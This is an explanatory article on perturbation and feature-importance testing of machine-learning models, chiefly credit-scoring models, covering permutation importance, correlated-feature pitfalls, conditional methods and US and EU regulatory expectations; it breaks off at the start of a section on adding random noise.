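# Feature fragility testing in machine-learning models: noise, manipulated inputs and reliance on unstable features

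## What a feature fragility test measures

A feature fragility test measures how much a machine-learning model's predictions or accuracy change when a tester alters some of its features, either with random noise or by deliberate manipulation. Features are the model's inputs, such as an applicant's income or the presence of a word in a text. Testers use the results to find models that rely on information that contains errors, will soon be out of date or is easy to fake. Banks run tests of this kind on models that score loan applicants, and researchers run similar ones on text classifiers.

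### Two predictions that hang on one detail

A hypothetical loan applicant states on her form that she has been in her present job for 23 months. The lender's model puts her chance of default at 10.4 per cent, and the lender refuses anyone above 10 per cent. If she had rounded to "2 years", as many people would, the model would have returned 9.6 per cent and she would have got the loan, even though rounding does not change her ability to repay.

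Another invented example is a film review that reads, "Superb cast, and the horror builds patiently to a fine last act." A program that sorts reviews into favourable and unfavourable marks this one unfavourable. If a tester replaces "horror" with "drama", the program marks it favourable, although the reviewer's opinion is the same. The program learned from reviews on a website whose users mostly disliked horror films, so it treats the word "horror" as evidence of an unfavourable review.

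The usual check on a model would probably miss both faults. Developers set aside part of their data before training and then measure how often the model is right on these held-out cases, which come from the same source as the training data. Suppose the held-out set has 10,000 reviews from the same website, 500 of them mention horror, and 400 of those are unfavourable. A program that marks all 500 unfavourable gets 100 wrong, one per cent of the set, so the word appears to be a useful predictor. On a site for horror enthusiasts, where 400 of every 500 such reviews are favourable, the same rule produces 400 errors for every 500 reviews. The check would probably miss the fault in the loan example for the same reason, since the held-out applicants filled in the same form and rounded their months in the same way.

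Held-out data can reveal overfitting, which means that a model has learned the noise in its training set. Prakash R, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing robustness of machine learning models using covariate perturbations*, describe how developers compare a model's performance on training and test data. A large gap suggests overfitting, but the comparison does not reveal reliance on a misleading cue that both sets share. Sudjianto and Zhang (2024), in *Model Validation Practice in Banking*, warn of bank models that predict well on historical data and fail on new cases. They call this "benign overfitting", although theorists mostly use that term for overfitting that does no harm.

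US bank supervisors made a related point in 2011 guidance that they have since withdrawn. They said that good results on held-out samples are no substitute for back-testing, which compares a model's forecasts with what actually happened in a period that the developers did not use (Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, 2024). Back-testing a loan model takes time because the loans have to run their course, but a perturbation test can start on the day the developers finish the model.

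### The test loop

A perturbation is a deliberate change to one or more features of an input, which the tester makes in order to see how the model responds. The budget is the limit on its size. The whole test is a loop of five steps:

1. Choose the features to change, for example the applicant's months in her job.
2. Change them within the budget, say by up to two months either way.
3. Run the model on the changed input.
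4. Compare the new output with the old one, or with the correct answer.
5. Interpret the difference, and decide whether the model, the feature or the test itself is at fault.

Testers repeat steps 2 to 4 many times. In the version that Prakash R and colleagues propose, the tester makes a number of copies of each case in a dataset, each with small random changes, and then summarises how much the predictions vary. With 20,000 applicants and 50 copies of each, the model has to run a million times, which takes little computing time for most scoring models. The tester only needs to be able to submit inputs and read outputs, which is useful when a bank buys a model from a vendor who keeps the code secret. US supervisors wrote in their 2011 guidance that a bank in that position might have to rely more on sensitivity analysis, their name for tests of this kind.

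A result means little without its perturbation budget. Every model passes at a budget of zero, and as the budget grows, the predictions of any useful model will and should change. A model that gives every applicant a 7 per cent chance of default would pass at any budget but be useless. Prakash R and colleagues note that a model whose output stays flat when important variables change a lot may have learned too little. They also find it easier to compare several models under the same perturbations than to judge one alone, because their measure of how much predictions change has no upper limit and so no natural pass mark.

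### Two ways to read the response

Step 4 needs a measure. Testers of credit models often use the AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. In credit scoring the positive cases are the borrowers who default. If $f$ is the model's score, $X^+$ a random defaulter and $X^-$ a random borrower who repaid, then

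$$\mathrm{AUC} = P\big(f(X^+) > f(X^-)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\big(f(X^+) = f(X^-)\big).$$

The AUC is the share of all possible pairs of one defaulter and one repayer in which the defaulter has the higher risk score, with a tie counting as half. Three defaulters and four repayers make 12 pairs. If the model orders 10 of them correctly, the AUC is 10/12, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The tester calculates the AUC before and after the perturbation and reports the drop.

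A decision flip is a change in the final decision, such as from refusal to approval. This happened to the applicant with 23 months in her job when the model's output moved by 0.8 percentage points and crossed the lender's cut-off. The tester needs to know the cut-off to count flips, but not who later defaulted, and so can count them for this week's applicants as well as for old loans.

A perturbation can change one of these measures and leave another unchanged. If it adds half a percentage point to everyone's predicted risk, the ranking and therefore the AUC stay the same, but every applicant who was between 9.5 and 10 per cent is now refused. If it instead reorders applicants whose risk lies between 1 and 4 per cent, the AUC may fall, but no decision changes.

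Some flips are unavoidable, because any cut-off leaves some applicants close to it. Sudjianto and Zhang hold that a small change in a customer's credit score or income should not lead to a dramatically different loan decision. That is a sensible aim for a portfolio, but no model with a hard cut-off can meet it for every applicant. With a cut-off of 10 per cent, an applicant at 10.01 per cent will flip under almost any perturbation, even if the model responds smoothly. Flips count against the model when they are frequent or come from large jumps in the score.

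### Importance, sensitivity and fragility

People often confuse a feature's importance with the model's sensitivity to it and reliance on it. A feature is important if the model predicts noticeably worse without the information in it. A common measure of importance is permutation importance, the loss of accuracy when the tester shuffles one feature's values among the cases. The model is sensitive to a feature if changing the feature's value changes the output. Reliance is the degree to which the model's predictions depend on the feature, and importance and sensitivity are both ways to gauge it.

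A feature is fragile if its value, or its link to the outcome, is likely to change through error, drift or manipulation. This depends on conditions outside the model. To judge fragility in a lending model, for example, a tester has to know who records the value, how often they get it wrong, whether the feature's link to repayment will last, and how hard it would be for an applicant to alter the entry.

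A feature's importance, the model's sensitivity to it and the reliability of its values can vary independently. A model might use only whether income exceeds $30,000. Income could then be very important to its accuracy, even though a 2 per cent change in income would change almost no predictions. In another model, the score might rise and fall sharply with months in a job, in a pattern unrelated to repayment. That model is sensitive to the feature, but the feature is unimportant because shuffling its values barely reduces accuracy. An applicant's own estimate of monthly spending may be very inaccurate, but the errors don't affect a model that ignores it.

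A feature fragility test is meant to find reliance on fragile features. Heavy reliance on a stable feature can be appropriate. A good credit model should respond strongly to a record of missed payments, for example, because the record usually comes from other lenders and the applicant cannot change it. In the test output, however, a large response to missed payments looks the same as a large response to a fragile feature such as months in a job. The volatility measure of Prakash R and colleagues has a similar limitation. When a prediction jumps under small changes, the prediction may be unstable, or the feature may have a sharp, systematic effect at that point, and the measure cannot distinguish between them. In both cases, someone who knows the data has to make the distinction.

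### The assumption that the correct answer stays the same

Most of these tests assume that the tester's changes to the input do not change the correct answer. A perturbation that meets this condition is called label-preserving. If a perturbation is not label-preserving, a changed prediction does not show that the model is fragile, because the new prediction may be correct.

When a tester changes a word in a text, a reader can usually check whether the right answer has changed too. Replacing "horror" with "drama" in a review leaves the reviewer's verdict alone, whereas replacing "superb" with "wooden" reverses part of it. This is harder to check in credit data. Suppose the tester raises an applicant's income by $400. If the $400 represents a clerical error, the applicant's finances have not changed and the prediction should hardly change. If it represents a pay rise, her finances have improved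 a little and the prediction should improve too. The number in the file is the same in both cases. The tester cannot look up the right answer either, because it is a probability of default, and each borrower either defaults or does not. It is reasonable to assume that the right answer stays the same if the change is small and there is a plausible explanation for how it came about.

Some input changes are safer to test than others. Sudjianto and Zhang distinguish noise tests, where a small response is acceptable, from invariance tests, where the tester changes something irrelevant, such as the formatting of the application data, and expects the same output. Switching a category, such as whether an account is in arrears, is among the least safe changes. Prakash R and colleagues caution that this is a large disturbance and that the applicant's other features would have to change with it. If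 they do not, the tester has created an off-distribution input, a combination of values unlike those in the training data, and the model's response to it may have little bearing on real applicants.

### Names and history

"Feature fragility" is a descriptive label, not the name of an established field. Most of the work appears under robustness testing, sensitivity analysis, stress testing or shortcut detection, and these terms overlap. Sensitivity analysis usually involves small changes, while stress testing involves extreme ones. Robustness is the broadest term. Prakash R and colleagues note that it also covers how a model performs when the population of cases or the link between features and outcome shifts. Shortcut detection is common in work on text and images. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has no bearing on the task, such as "horror" in the example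 above.

Statisticians used the word "robustness" before machine learning existed, at first for methods whose results a few extreme data points could not distort. According to Prakash R and colleagues, the statistician George Box appears to have been the first to discuss the robustness of models, in 1979. He wanted procedures whose answers are "insensitive to departures, of a kind which occur in practice, from ideal assumptions". The phrase "of a kind which occur in practice" still matters to testers because it excludes perturbations that no real applicant would produce.

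Early work after Box dealt with simple models that assumed too much about the data. Larger samples and faster computers then allowed much more flexible models, which raised the opposite concern that they could fit almost anything, including noise. Developers restrain these models during training with regularisation, which penalises complexity. They adopted perturbation tests to check the finished model.

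Banks had a practical reason to take up these tests, because supervisors advised them in the 2011 guidance to use sensitivity analysis where it suited the model. The supervisors warned that unexpectedly large changes in output after small changes in input can indicate instability. They recommended varying several inputs at once to reveal unexpected interactions, and trying extreme values to find where the model stops working. If the tests went badly, management was to consider modifying the model, limiting its use or replacing it. Prakash R and colleagues, who worked in the model-risk group of the US bank Wells Fargo, wrote their paper while that guidance was in force, as did Sudjianto and Zhang.

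### What supervisors and the law require of credit models

In the US, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced the 2011 text on 17 April 2026. The new version, in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is much less specific about testing. Its examples are out-of-sample tests, out-of-time tests (on cases from a different period than the training data), comparisons of alternative assumptions, and a critical look at data quality and inputs. Sensitivity analysis does not appear. A bank could easily justify a fragility test as a check on data quality and inputs, but the guidance does not call for one.

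The guidance is explicitly non-binding, and a bank that departs from it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. Supervisors can still act on violations of law, or on unsafe practices that stem from poor management of model risk. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They exclude generative and agentic AI (systems that produce content or carry out tasks on their own), but conventional credit-scoring models are within scope, including those that use machine learning.

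The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) bulletin also withdrew the agency's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models and announced that the three agencies would soon ask for information on banks' use of AI. Meanwhile, supervision has continued through ordinary examinations. Unnamed sources in CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* said examiners ask banks to map their use of AI in lending and rely on existing frameworks, including model risk management.

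In the European Union the requirement is law, but it does not yet apply. The AI Act classes credit scoring as a high-risk use. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation moved the date for credit scoring and other stand-alone uses to 2 December 2027. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026. Its text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), does not change the wording of Article 15, which covers robustness. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a high-risk system in use before the start date generally comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

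Article 15 requires systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must state the accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. Systems must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies, particularly those that arise from their interaction with people, according to the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. This fits a mistyped income or a rounded job history well, but it is less clear how Article 15 treats deliberate manipulation. The summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page puts adversarial examples, which are inputs crafted to make a model go wrong, under cybersecurity along with data poisoning. An applicant who shades an answer to gain a few points doesn't seem to be carrying out a cyber-attack, though the effect on the score may be the same.

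Article 15 sets no pass mark and prescribes no specific test. The Commission is to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. Technical standards could fill in the detail, but Legal 500 reports that their delay was one reason for the postponement. A lender preparing for 2027 without those standards must decide which features to perturb, how far to move them and how much the output may change.

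## Choosing which features to test

A credit model can have hundreds of features, and a tester rarely has time to perturb each one carefully. Bank analysts usually shorten the list by ranking features by importance. *Supervised Machine Learning Techniques* (2020), an overview of methods for banks, describes how the analyst computes an importance score for every feature, takes the highest-scoring ones and uses knowledge of the business to judge whether they make sense. A fragility tester needs this ranking but also has to rank the features by how easily their values can go wrong.

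### How permutation importance works

The statistician Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance in 2001 for random forests, which are models that average the predictions of many decision trees. The method works with any model:

1. Run the model on cases whose outcomes are known and record the average loss, which is a measure of error such as the squared gap between prediction and outcome.
2. Shuffle one feature's values among the cases and leave all the other features alone.
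3. Run the model again and record the new average loss.
4. Subtract the old loss from the new one.
5. Repeat with fresh shuffles, average the results and move on to the next feature.

If $f$ is the model, $L$ the loss, $y_i$ the outcome of case $i$, $x_i$ its features and $x_i^{\pi,j}$ the same features after the shuffle of feature $j$, then the importance from one shuffle of $N$ cases is

$$I_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(y_i, f(x_i^{\pi,j})\big) \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big).$$

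Suppose a very simple model starts every borrower at a default risk of 0.1. It adds 0.6 if the borrower missed a payment in the past year and 0.1 if her income is under $30,000. The tester has four old loans:

| Borrower | Missed a payment | Income under $30,000 | Predicted risk | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | 0.8 | defaulted | 0.04 |
| B | yes | no | 0.7 | defaulted | 0.09 |
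| C | no | yes | 0.2 | repaid | 0.04 |
| D | no | no | 0.1 | repaid | 0.01 |

The average loss is 0.045. If a shuffle swaps the payment records of A and C, the model gives A a risk of 0.2 and C a risk of 0.8. The average loss rises to 0.345, so missed payments have an importance of 0.30. If a shuffle swaps the incomes of A and D, the loss rises only to 0.065, so income has an importance of 0.02. Swapping the incomes of B and C instead would lower the loss and give income an importance of −0.02. Over all 24 orderings, the importance of income averages zero, because low income is as common among these defaulters as among the repayers.

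The model still uses income, since crossing the $30,000 line changes anyone's predicted risk by ten percentage points. This doesn't improve accuracy on these four loans, so a score based on loss doesn't detect it. Dorador (2025), in *One Permutation Is All You Need*, instead averages the absolute change in the predictions and ignores the outcomes. Both income swaps then score 0.05 (before he rescales the scores to add up to one). This measure suits a fragility test better, because an applicant can exploit a feature whether or not it improves the model's accuracy.

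Dorador also replaces the random shuffles with a single fixed one. He sorts the cases by the feature's value and moves every value halfway round the list, so a second analyst gets the same score. In simulated classification tasks where the true importances were known, the fixed shuffle's scores had a correlation of about 0.95 with them, against 0.88 for the average of ten random shuffles. Some of that gain may come from how he scores the change rather than from the fixed shuffle. The correlations between his simulated features were also 0.3 or less, and many pairs of features in a loan file are probably more strongly correlated.

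According to *Model Transparency and Interpretability* (2022), a survey written for insurers, feature importance scores computed on the training data indicate how much the model relies on a feature, while scores computed on held-out data indicate how much the feature contributes to performance on new cases. Dorador accepts training data because whether a model overfits has no bearing on how much it relies on a feature.

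### Shuffled data can contain impossible applicants

Suppose one borrower earns $2,000 a month and pays $500 on her mortgage, while another earns $15,000 and pays $4,500. A shuffle that swaps their incomes produces an applicant who earns $2,000 and pays $4,500. No lender would have granted that mortgage, so the training data contain nobody like her. The model still makes a prediction for this off-distribution input, and that prediction is used to calculate the importance score of income.

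In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019; journal version with Siyu Zhou, 2021) argued that permutation importance is misleading whenever features are correlated and the model is flexible, because shuffling a feature creates unrealistic combinations of values. In their example of a medical model that includes both sex and pregnancy, shuffling pregnancy status tests the model on pregnant men about as often as on pregnant women.

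To check the argument against a known answer, Hooker and Mentch generated data from a formula with ten features, all between 0 and 1. Five of the features had a coefficient of 1, one had a coefficient of 0, and the remaining four had coefficients of 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. They trained random forests, small neural networks and linear models on 2,000 cases at a time. When all the features were independent, all three kinds of model ranked them correctly. Hooker and Mentch then gave the first two features a correlation of 0.9 and left their coefficients at 1. The forests and neural networks now ranked these two above the other features with a coefficient of 1, and often above the one with a coefficient of 1.2. The linear models still ranked the features correctly. More data helped when the correlation was weak, but at high correlations the two features still ranked too high with 5,000 cases.

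A simpler simulation showed where the error comes from. The outcome depended only on feature $x_1$, but a second feature, $x_2$, had a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$. On a graph of $x_1$ against $x_2$, the training cases lie close to the diagonal, but the shuffled cases fill the whole square. A decision tree predicts by averaging the training cases that fall in the same region as the new one. In the empty corner where $x_1$ is high and $x_2$ is low, the nearest training cases have either two high values or two low ones, and some trees in the forest use the high cases while others use the low ones. Shuffling $x_2$ can therefore change the prediction a lot, even though $x_2$ has no effect on the outcome. With neural networks, predictions in the empty corners instead vary widely from one trained network to the next, which inflates the score.

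The distortion can be very large on real data. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear regression to house values in 506 districts of Boston. The regression included interaction terms, which let the effect of one feature depend on another. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large plots raised the squared error by about 220. Predicting the average value for every house would give a squared error of only about 84, the variance of house values in the data. After the shuffle, the regression was therefore far worse than a model that uses no features, which is hard to explain by lost information. Linear models were safe in Hooker and Mentch's simulation because each feature had the same effect everywhere, and interaction terms break that condition.

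Dorador thinks the criticism is undeserved. He distinguishes a feature's importance in the world, its importance to a class of models that could be retrained, and its importance to one fixed model. He argues that someone testing a fixed model should ignore the correlation between features, because the aim is to learn how the model uses an input, not whether other inputs could replace it. His argument defines what the tester wants to measure, but it does not make the model's output for someone who earns $2,000 and has a $4,500 mortgage payment relevant to real applicants.

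Some inputs of this kind do occur in the situations that fragility testing covers, though. If a clerk adds an extra zero to an applicant's income, or the applicant inflates it, the recorded income changes but the mortgage payment doesn't. A plain shuffle therefore gives some information about errors that affect one field at a time, but it exaggerates them because it replaces the whole value with another applicant's, and does so for nearly every applicant. A tester can reasonably use it to choose features for a closer test with realistic changes, but not to estimate damage.

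### How a substitute hides reliance

Correlation can also make a feature look less important than it is. If two features carry much the same information, a model may rely partly on each, and shuffling one leaves the other intact. *Model Transparency and Interpretability* lists as a disadvantage of the method that adding a correlated feature lowers the original feature's score. Random forests are more likely to spread their reliance in this way because they consider only a random sample of features at each split, so a substitute can be used when the main feature is not in the sample, as *Supervised Machine Learning Techniques* notes.

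Hooker and Mentch derive a formula for linear models that makes the effect easy to calculate. With squared error, the expected importance of a feature is $2\beta^2$ times its variance, where $\beta$ is its coefficient. Imagine a linear model with two features, stated income and salary deposits, each scaled to have a variance of 1. Their correlation is 0.9 and each has a coefficient of 0.5. Shuffling either one alone gives a score of $2 \times 0.5^2 = 0.5$. If the tester instead shuffles them as a pair, so that each applicant receives both values from the same stranger, the score is

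$$2\,\big(0.5^2 + 0.5^2 + 2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.9\big) = 1.9.$$

The pair's importance is almost twice the sum of the two separate scores. A third feature with a score of 0.8 would rank above both, although the model relies far more on earnings than on that feature.

The error can also go the other way with the same two features. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) points out that shuffling one of two near-duplicates can raise the loss sharply if the model uses both, because the shuffled pair no longer resembles anything in the data. If the coefficients were 5 and −4, the two features would almost cancel each other for real applicants, but they would score 50 and 32 when shuffled separately. A tester therefore can't correct the scores of two highly correlated features by a rule of thumb and has to examine the features together.

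### Shuffling among similar cases

Carolin Strobl and colleagues proposed conditional permutation in 2008. The tester shuffles a feature only among cases with similar values for the other features. For example, the tester could shuffle income only among borrowers whose mortgage payments are between $1,400 and $1,600. This produces very few applicants with impossible combinations of values, and the score measures the information that the feature adds to the others.

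Conditional permutation makes the problem of substitutes worse for a tester looking for reliance. In the linear example, salary deposits account for 81 per cent of the variance of stated income. Conditional permutation can only disturb the remaining 19 per cent, so the score drops from 0.5 to 0.095 although the coefficient is unchanged. Borgonovo and colleagues found the same pattern when they calculated the correct conditional scores for Hooker and Mentch's ten-feature formula. The first two features scored 0.167 each when independent and 0.033 at a correlation of 0.9. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) argues that conditional permutation can therefore substantially underestimate importance when features are highly correlated.

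The method is also slow. Foote and Krizanc (2025) note in *TRIP* that it has worked well on datasets of up to about 500 cases but becomes impractical as the number of cases grows, and even a small lender's loan book has more than 500 loans.

### Retraining without the feature

The tester can also remove the feature, train a new model on the remaining features and measure how much the loss rises. Statisticians call this leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO. A variant shuffles the feature before training, so the new model has the same number of inputs but learns to ignore the shuffled one. Neither version runs a model on impossible applicants.

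Hooker and Mentch compared four methods: conditional shuffling, removing the feature, shuffling before retraining, and conditional shuffling with retraining. All four ranked the ten features in the same order, apart from random variation, and all lowered the scores of the two correlated features. They then trained a random forest on hourly bicycle rentals with 14 features. Temperature ranked high under ordinary permutation importance, but low when they shuffled it before retraining. The data also include a "feels-like" temperature, which the retrained model probably used instead.

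If the loss hardly rises when a lender retrains its model without a fragile feature such as stated income, the lender can drop that feature with little effect on performance. But this test gives little information about the model now in use, which may rely heavily on stated income even if a replacement wouldn't have to. A bank that bought its model from a vendor usually can't retrain it, and even for a bank that can, testing hundreds of features this way takes a lot of computing.

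Like conditional permutation, removing one feature at a time can understate the importance of a feature that has a substitute, because the substitute remains. The most reliable check Hooker and Mentch know of is to remove or shuffle pairs of features together and then retrain the model. They show that the joint result cannot be derived from any set of single-feature scores. *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests* (2026) applies this idea to groups of related features and recommends removing them rather than shuffling them. If only one feature is shuffled, a random forest rarely splits on it, so shuffling and removing it give nearly the same accuracy. If several are shuffled, some splits have only shuffled candidates, which makes the forest less accurate for reasons unrelated to the lost information.

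### Detecting when a score is unreliable

Because the alternatives take much more computation, Foote and Krizanc designed a test of whether the permutation score is good enough. TRIP (Test for Reliable Interpretation via Permutation) works on random forests and measures extrapolation directly. After a shuffle, each altered case lands in one final region, or leaf, of every tree. TRIP calculates the distance between the altered case and the training cases in those leaves, and averages it over all the trees. A large average means that the forest bases its prediction on training cases that are not much like the altered one.

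Some distance is normal even for an independent feature, so the tester adds a column of random numbers to the data before training as a baseline. For each case, the program compares the distance after shuffling a real feature with the distance after shuffling the random column. It then swaps the two labels at random many times to find how often chance alone would produce a difference this large. A low p-value indicates that shuffling the feature forces the forest to extrapolate.

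In simulations with 500 cases and two features correlated at 0.75, the p-values for the correlated features were between 0.0001 and 0.0002, while the median p-value for the independent features was well above 0.5. TRIP also detected two features that were the sine and cosine of the same angle. These depend on each other completely but have a correlation of zero, so a tester would have missed them by checking only a table of correlations. In another simulation, six of eight features formed two correlated groups. Ordinary permutation importance ranked the two independent features last, but conditional permutation ranked them first.

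Foote and Krizanc treat the conditional score as the truth, so they count any reliance that a feature shares with a substitute as inflation. Their results are therefore good evidence that TRIP detects extrapolation, but weaker evidence that the ordinary ranking was wrong about what the model uses. They also advise against a fixed threshold of 0.05, because moderate extrapolation can reorder features with similar scores.

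The test weakens as the number of features grows, because distances between cases become more alike in high dimensions. In simulations with 50 to 150 cases and up to 250 features, the p-values of correlated features rose towards those of independent ones, and larger samples helped only slightly. Foote and Krizanc suggest first combining related features into a few composite ones. They reduced 630 genes from prostate-cancer patients and healthy people to seven composites, and the test still roughly indicated which scores to distrust. A lender with several hundred features would face the same difficulty, and combining them would lose some detail about which field on the form is responsible.

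### Keeping shuffled values plausible

Borgonovo and colleagues propose a different way to avoid impossible applicants. Their main algorithm has four steps, which income illustrates well:

1. Replace each feature's values with normal scores. An applicant with the median income gets 0, and one at about the 84th percentile gets 1.
2. Use a flexible regression to predict each applicant's income score from her other features.
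3. Shuffle only the residuals, which are the gaps between the actual and predicted scores, and add each applicant's new residual to her own prediction.
4. Convert the resulting scores back into incomes.

An applicant with a large mortgage payment keeps a high predicted income and receives only another applicant's residual, which is the deviation from the predicted value. The conversion in steps 1 and 4 keeps every new income within the range that occurs in the data. Shuffling residuals without that conversion still produced some impossible combinations in their example.

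Their other strategy uses knockoffs instead of the shuffled residuals. A knockoff is a synthetic copy of a feature that has the same relationship to the other features as the original but carries no extra information about the outcome. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that both strategies produce realistic data if the features follow a Gaussian copula, which means that once each feature is transformed to follow a bell curve, they depend on each other as jointly normal variables do. Many credit features may not fit this assumption. For example, the number of missed payments is zero for most borrowers, and transforming the count can't spread those identical values along a bell curve.

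On the ten-feature formula, both strategies came close to the correct conditional scores for linear models and neural networks, but were more variable for random forests. On the Boston data they disagreed. The score for large-plot zoning, about 220 under ordinary shuffling, fell to 0.72 with shuffled residuals but only to 54 with knockoffs. Both strategies estimate the same quantity under ideal conditions, so a 75-fold difference suggests that these data did not meet those conditions. Once that score fell, property tax and access to highways became the most important features in the regression, as they already were in a neural network trained on the same houses. The random forest's scores hardly changed, which is surprising given how badly forests did in Hooker and Mentch's simulation. A tester therefore can't tell from the type of model alone how much extrapolation will affect the scores.

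Both strategies are forms of conditional permutation, so they also give low scores to features with good substitutes. Borgonovo and colleagues tried another measure, which moves a feature by a small step within a narrow band of its actual value and records how steeply the prediction changes. It gave the two correlated features the same score as the other features with a coefficient of 1. A tester would want this from a measure of reliance, though the size of the scores depends on the width of the bands.

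### Moving correlated features together

Dorador's paper introduces "systemic" importance, which extends his single-shuffle method to changes that spread through correlated inputs. He presents it as a stress test and uses two case studies to show how an auditor could look for hidden reliance on protected attributes such as gender or race.

A linear example illustrates the reasoning, though it is not Dorador's own formula. Suppose a model has coefficients $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ for features $x_1$ and $x_2$, and $x_2$ typically rises by $\rho$ when $x_1$ rises by one unit. Raising $x_1$ alone by one unit changes the prediction by $\beta_1$. If $x_2$ also changes as it usually does in the data, the prediction changes by $\beta_1 + \rho\beta_2$, which can be large even if $\beta_1$ is zero. For example, a lender may leave gender out of its model and still give men and women different scores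 because the model uses occupation. A test of gender's direct effect would not detect this difference.

Whether to change features together or separately depends on the cause of the change being tested. In a recession, incomes, savings and card spending fall together, so the tester should lower them together. When an applicant overstates her income, her savings do not grow, so a test that raised both would simulate a larger misstatement than she made. Correlations in past data may also not hold in the future, since people who lose a job sometimes borrow more on their cards to keep up their spending.

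### Rankings change from one sample to the next

Even after dealing with correlated features, a tester has to decide how far to trust the ranking. Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, randomly split each dataset in a large collection of public datasets into training and test sets 100 times and compared the top-ranked features from each split. One of their measures, average overlap, is the average of the shares of features that two rankings have in common in their top one, top two, top three and so on. If one run ranks income, missed payments and account age highest, and the next ranks missed payments, income and card balance highest, the shares are 0, 1 and 2/3, and the average overlap is 0.56.

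Stability was low overall, and lower for classification than for regression. It also varied greatly between methods. On one genetic dataset, permutation importance with a random forest had an average overlap above 0.9, while every other method was below 0.3. Different methods also ranked the same features differently on the same data. Gan and colleagues found no association between how well a model predicted and how stable its ranking was.

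Many different models can fit the same data almost equally well. Researchers call these models the Rashomon set. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, proposed reporting the range of a feature's importance across all the well-performing models of a given type. If the range starts at zero, at least one good model can do without the feature. However, the range can depend on the sample. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) gives an example in which a feature's range is −0.1 to 0.33 in one resampled version of a dataset, so some good models don't need it. In another version, the range is 0.33 to 0.36, which would make the feature essential.

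There is less evidence from credit scoring. In *A Benchmark Study on the Stability of Interpretability in Credit Scoring*, Sepúlveda, Baesens and Verdonck perturbed synthetic and real credit data and measured how consistently the features were ranked by SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the features and differs from permutation importance. They conclude that predictive performance alone does not show that a credit model is reliable, but their abstract does not report how much the rankings changed.

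Some features stay important in every near-optimal model. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) gives an example using credit data from FICO, the US company behind a widely used credit score. The strongest feature was an external risk estimate, a score that banks often buy from an outside agency. It remained important in all of these models after the analysis accounted for the other recorded features. Features missing from the data could change this, and the paper's range of possible importance widens as it allows for more influence from them.

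A fragility test examines a fixed model, the one in production, so the existence of other good models doesn't change which features matter. The features' scores can still vary by chance from one sample of applicants to another. A sensible precaution is to recompute the scores on many resampled sets and shortlist every feature that reaches the top group in a fair share of them. The tester should also recompute the ranking after each retraining, because it may change considerably even if the new model is just as accurate.

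### Ranking features by fragility

The tester now has to judge how fragile each shortlisted feature is. The lender's application process should show who supplies each value and who checks it. To estimate the error rate for income, the lender can compare stated incomes with payslips in 200 randomly chosen files. If 30 of them differ by more than 5 per cent, the estimated error rate is 15 per cent, with a margin of about five percentage points either way. The sample has to be random because the files that staff have already checked are mostly those that looked suspicious. Without an experiment, the hardest thing to judge is how difficult a value is to fake. That depends on the time and money needed, the risk of being caught, and whether the person has to know how the feature affects the model's output.

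The table below shows the importance and fragility of four features in an imaginary lender's model. The figures are invented, and another lender's could be quite different.

| Feature | AUC drop when shuffled | Who supplies it | Verified? | Common error | Cost to fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.025 | Applicant | Only for large loans | Gross pay entered as net | Low for small loans |
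| Repayment history | 0.060 | Other lenders, through a credit bureau | By the bureau's sources | Two people's files mixed up | High |
| Loan purpose | 0.004 | Applicant, from a menu | No | Two purposes but one box | Almost nothing |
| Phone use | 0.020 | Lender's app | Recorded automatically | Shared or new phone | Low once the rule is known |

Repayment history is the most important feature in the table and the least worrying, because the main way to improve it is to pay debts on time, and an applicant who does that really is a better risk. The tester should check what happens when the bureau mixes up two files, but has little reason to look for easy ways to manipulate the feature.

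Income deserves the closest attention because the model relies on it and nobody checks it for small loans. The lender could test small and large loans separately, since the income field is much less fragile when staff ask for a payslip.

Phone use looks slightly less important than income, but the two may be substitutes, because people who earn more tend to spend more on calls and data. Suppose the tester shuffles them together and the AUC drops by 0.070. That is well above 0.045, the sum of their separate scores, and more than the drop for repayment history. The model therefore depends most on a pair of features that are both fairly easy to change. Recording calls automatically does little to prevent manipulation, because even if the app counts them perfectly, an applicant who learns that the model rewards regular calls can make more of them.

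A feature that is easy to fake belongs in the test whenever the model responds to it at all, even if its importance is low. Loan purpose, for example, would be left out if features were chosen by importance alone. Suppose 2 per cent of applicants choose "business" and the model adds three percentage points to their predicted risk. A shuffle changes whether the entry reads "business" for only about 4 per cent of applicants, so the average effect is tiny. Yet anyone in that 2 per cent can remove the three points by choosing "home improvement" instead. Importance misses this because it averages the effect over all applicants.

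## Adding random noise to tabular features

After shortlisting features, the tester generates changes to their values. The simplest way is to add random noise, which imitates accidental errors. Credit data usually come as a table with a row for each applicant and a column for each feature. The columns hold amounts of money, whole-number counts and categories, and noise that suits one type can be useless or absurd for another.

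### Raw noise

The raw method changes each value by a random amount in proportion to the feature's standard deviation, a measure of how widely its values are spread:

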